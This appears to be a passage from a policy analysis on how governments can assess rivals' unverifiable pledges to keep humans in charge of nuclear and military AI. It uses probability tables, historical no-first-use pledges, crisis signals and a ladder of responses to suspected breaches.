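| Evidence | Restrained states that would show it | Unrestrained states that would show it | New estimate that the state is restrained |
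|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a declaration | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| It takes a costly act | 70% | 10% | 91% |
| It does not take the costly act | 30% | 90% | 33% |

The last row depends on whether restrained states could realistically have carried out the act. If the act were so difficult that only 15 per cent of them managed it, its absence would lower the estimate only from 60 per cent to 59 per cent. The present situation with software is closer to this case.

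The same method applies to Beijing's silence about Shenzhen. Suppose an analyst was 70 per cent confident in Bessent's account before reading the Chinese readout. Suppose also that China would leave a real agreement of this kind out of a readout 50 per cent of the time, and would say nothing 95 per cent of the time if there was no agreement. The silence should then lower the analyst's confidence to about 55 per cent, which weakens Bessent's account but does not disprove it.

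Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice. Ten newspaper reports of one television interview are one piece of evidence, and so are a budget document and a newspaper article based on it.

Writing down the percentages before the evidence arrives also helps analysts, who may otherwise treat both an act and its opposite as proof of hostility and learn nothing from either. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested that the men might be more dangerous if they went to work making atomic weapons. He could have been right, but an increase of the same size probably wouldn't have reassured him either.

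### Behaviour that rivals can watch

Outsiders can watch several kinds of behaviour for signs that a state is automating, though each has innocent explanations.

| Indicator | What might suggest automation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Less money for warning staff and more for software | Much of the spending is secret, and one budget line can pay for both nuclear and conventional systems |
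| Procurement | A contract to connect warning software to launch equipment | Suppliers exaggerate, and many projects fail before anyone uses them |
| Commanders' speeches | A commander describes AI as central to nuclear operations | The speaker may want money, hope to frighten a rival or be expressing a personal view |
| Exercises | Orders go out faster than officers could have assessed the warning | Crews may know the script in advance, and software may behave differently in a drill |
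| Alert practices | Forces respond within minutes although few officers are on duty | A state may have raised its alert because of another rival, while a software change may leave no visible trace |

Speeches are especially easy to overrate as evidence because they are public and quotable. In July 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China might have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked it with conventional ones. This contradicted official policy, and the foreign ministry said he was giving his personal opinion. Zhu taught at a military university and did not command missiles. Admiral Correll, as head of US Strategic Command, does have the relevant authority, but when he said in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission, he did not specify where the software was.

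Analysts also need to check that a state's behaviour is relevant to the promise they are judging. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions are good evidence of rivalry, but a state can compete hard over chips and still keep officers in charge of its missiles.

*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts the three leaders' nuclear vow with their conduct. The five recognised nuclear powers made the same vow in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, and Trump ordered the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing. These are fair reasons to doubt the leaders' sincerity, but none strictly breaks the vow. The vow is so general that almost nothing short of nuclear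 war could break it, so a rival cannot use a state's peacetime behaviour to check whether the state is keeping it.

### How rivals read no-first-use pledges

Promises not to use nuclear weapons first provide a long record of how governments judge nuclear promises they cannot check. In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made such a pledge in a message to the UN. Western governments mostly dismissed it as propaganda. They thought Soviet conventional forces in Europe were stronger than NATO's, so Moscow was giving up an option it needed less than NATO did while putting pressure on NATO to give up the same option.

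Soviet nuclear forces looked much the same after the pledge. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote a few weeks later that the pledge would require changes in military training and stricter control over nuclear weapons, but outsiders had little means of confirming this. After German reunification, researchers found East German military records that described plans and exercises for using nuclear weapons early in a European war. The records supported the sceptics, although armed forces rehearse many operations that their leaders might never order.

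Russia dropped the pledge in November 1993, when its conventional forces were much weaker than the Soviet Union's had been. The pledge had lasted about as long as the military balance that made it easy to keep. A rival assessing a pledge about nuclear AI should ask what conditions make it easy to keep now and whether they will last. A government may be content with human warning officers while missiles take thirty minutes to arrive, but may reconsider if a neighbour deploys missiles that take five.

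China has promised since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For decades its forces fitted the promise much better than Soviet forces had. China had only a few missiles that could reach the United States, and it generally stored warheads separately from missiles. A first strike against a superpower with that force would have been nearly suicidal. But poverty and technical limits could also explain the small arsenal, so it was never conclusive evidence that China was sincere.

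American officials have questioned whether China's no-first-use pledge would hold if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces, and Indian analysts have asked whether the pledge covers territory that China claims. The recent growth of China's arsenal adds to these doubts, but it doesn't break the pledge, because a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike also has reason to build more.

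Adopting launch on warning would weaken China's no-first-use pledge in a different way. If its warning software raised a false alarm and China's leaders believed it, they could use nuclear weapons first while thinking they were keeping the pledge. The value of a no-first-use pledge therefore depends partly on the quality of the state's warning system.

China has never broken its 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but this is weak evidence that the pledge is sincere. China has not faced a war in which using them first would clearly have helped it, so an insincere government would probably have behaved the same way. A long peacetime record of human control over nuclear AI would likewise be weak evidence that a state would keep that control in a crisis.

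### What would change the judgement on Shenzhen

Little had followed from Shenzhen by early December. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to the Chinese readout, they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include a sentence on military AI.

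The three-power dialogue on nuclear risks is another possible route, but it has no date. Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, and China's foreign minister promised only that officials from the three countries would keep coordinating.

An analyst could record in advance what each outcome would mean:

- A Chinese text that repeats Bessent's sentence about military decisions would confirm most of his account.
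- A joint definition of "major military action" that names nuclear weapons would turn the understanding into something a rival could test.
- A statement from either defence ministry would count for more than another interview with the Treasury secretary.
- A Chinese denial, or an American explanation that "involved" includes watching an automated system, would leave the 2024 statement as the only useful text.
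- Silence after Miami would lower confidence slightly, since trade will probably dominate that meeting.

Even the best of these outcomes would be a declaration, so it would justify a small adjustment, like the one from 60 to 64 per cent. A larger adjustment would require a costly act.

### What changes in a crisis

Reading sealed records or comparing budgets takes weeks, but in a crisis a leader may want an answer within the hour. The government therefore has to rely more on judgements it made in peacetime, and its staff should already have written down what they expect to see if a rival is only preparing to defend itself.

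The rival also has stronger motives to cheat in a crisis. Suppose an analyst was 91 per cent confident in peacetime that the rival was restrained. If a third of restrained governments would switch on forbidden software in a severe crisis, the analyst's confidence should fall to 61 per cent when one begins, even without any suspicious activity.

In a crisis, ordinary faults also start to look like breaches. In October 2010 a hardware failure cut off launch crews at an American base in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, with no further consequences. A rival that detected a similar break in contact during a confrontation might wonder whether software had taken over from the crews. Such breaks would also be more common then, because of jamming, damaged cables and hurried repairs.

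Suppose a forbidden system has a 50 per cent chance of producing an odd signal, such as a launch network reconfiguring itself without a visible human order. Suppose also that a restrained state has a 10 per cent chance of producing the same signal by accident in peacetime and a 40 per cent chance in a crisis.

| | Chance of a breach before the signal | Chance after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 9% | 32% |
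| Crisis | 39% | 45% |

The signal more than triples the estimate in peacetime but barely changes it in a crisis. Leaders, however, are likely to give the signal more weight in a crisis because they are already frightened. An adviser could help by telling them that most of the danger comes from the crisis itself and that the signal adds little.

A receiver's reaction is also a signal to the other side. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. How close the Soviet Union came to real alarm remains disputed. But if Soviet officers did fear an attack, a matching American alert would have seemed to confirm that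 fear.

A broken promise about software is also different from an attack. If a government learns that a rival has broken such a promise by automating part of its warning system, it has reason to fear that the system could make a mistake. Raising its own alert level would make that mistake more likely. It is safer to avoid sudden movements near the rival's sensors and ask the rival about the automation.

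### Responding to a suspected breach

A government needs to be more certain of a breach before responding if a mistaken response would do more harm. Suppose responding to a real breach has a benefit of B and responding to an innocent event does harm of C. Responding makes sense once the chance of a breach exceeds C ÷ (B + C). If B is 40, the threshold is about 2 per cent for a private question (C = 1), 50 per cent for a public accusation (C = 40) and 60 per cent for a suspension (C = 60). With these illustrative numbers, both the 32 per cent and the 45 per cent estimates above would justify a question but not an accusation.

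| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private query to a named official | One odd observation | It reveals what the receiver's sensors can detect |
| Request for particular evidence, such as a sealed record of an officer's decision | The answer does not fit the observation | The other state may refuse in order to protect a legitimate secret |
| Meeting of technical officers | Several independent observations | The other state can use the talks to delay |
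| Public accusation, preferably with allies | Strong evidence and no adequate answer | Leaders may refuse to back down in public |
| Suspension of a matching commitment, with terms for restoring it | Evidence strong enough to persuade allies | The other state may suspend more in return |

Private queries have cleared up misunderstandings. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos at Soviet missile fields and suspected they would hold missiles beyond the agreed limit. It raised the matter in a private commission the two countries had set up under their 1972 arms agreements. The Soviets replied that the silos housed launch-control centres, and by 1977 American intelligence had enough evidence to accept this. A public accusation in 1973 would have been wrong and hard to withdraw.

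Queries are much less effective against deliberate cheating. The United States privately raised its concern about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It accused Russia in public in 2014, suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty six months later. Russia denied the violation throughout and kept the missile. Six years of increasingly strong responses gave the United States time to persuade its allies but did not bring Russia back into compliance.

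The suspected state can make these responses easier or harder. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan announced the incident the next day and demanded an explanation, but India did not publicly admit the accident until 11 March. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and later dismissed three officers. Pakistan's restraint mattered more than anything India did to reassure it. If the missile had landed during the fighting between the two countries in May 2025, India's two days of silence could have been far more dangerous.

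A state that reaches the last step must choose carefully which commitment to suspend. It could stop inviting the rival's officers to exercises, or resume work on software that ranks strike options. It should not suspend human control over its own launch decisions, because that control protects both states. It should specify what would end the suspension, for example an observed drill and a written explanation within 90 days, so that a government that has made an honest error can restore the arrangement.
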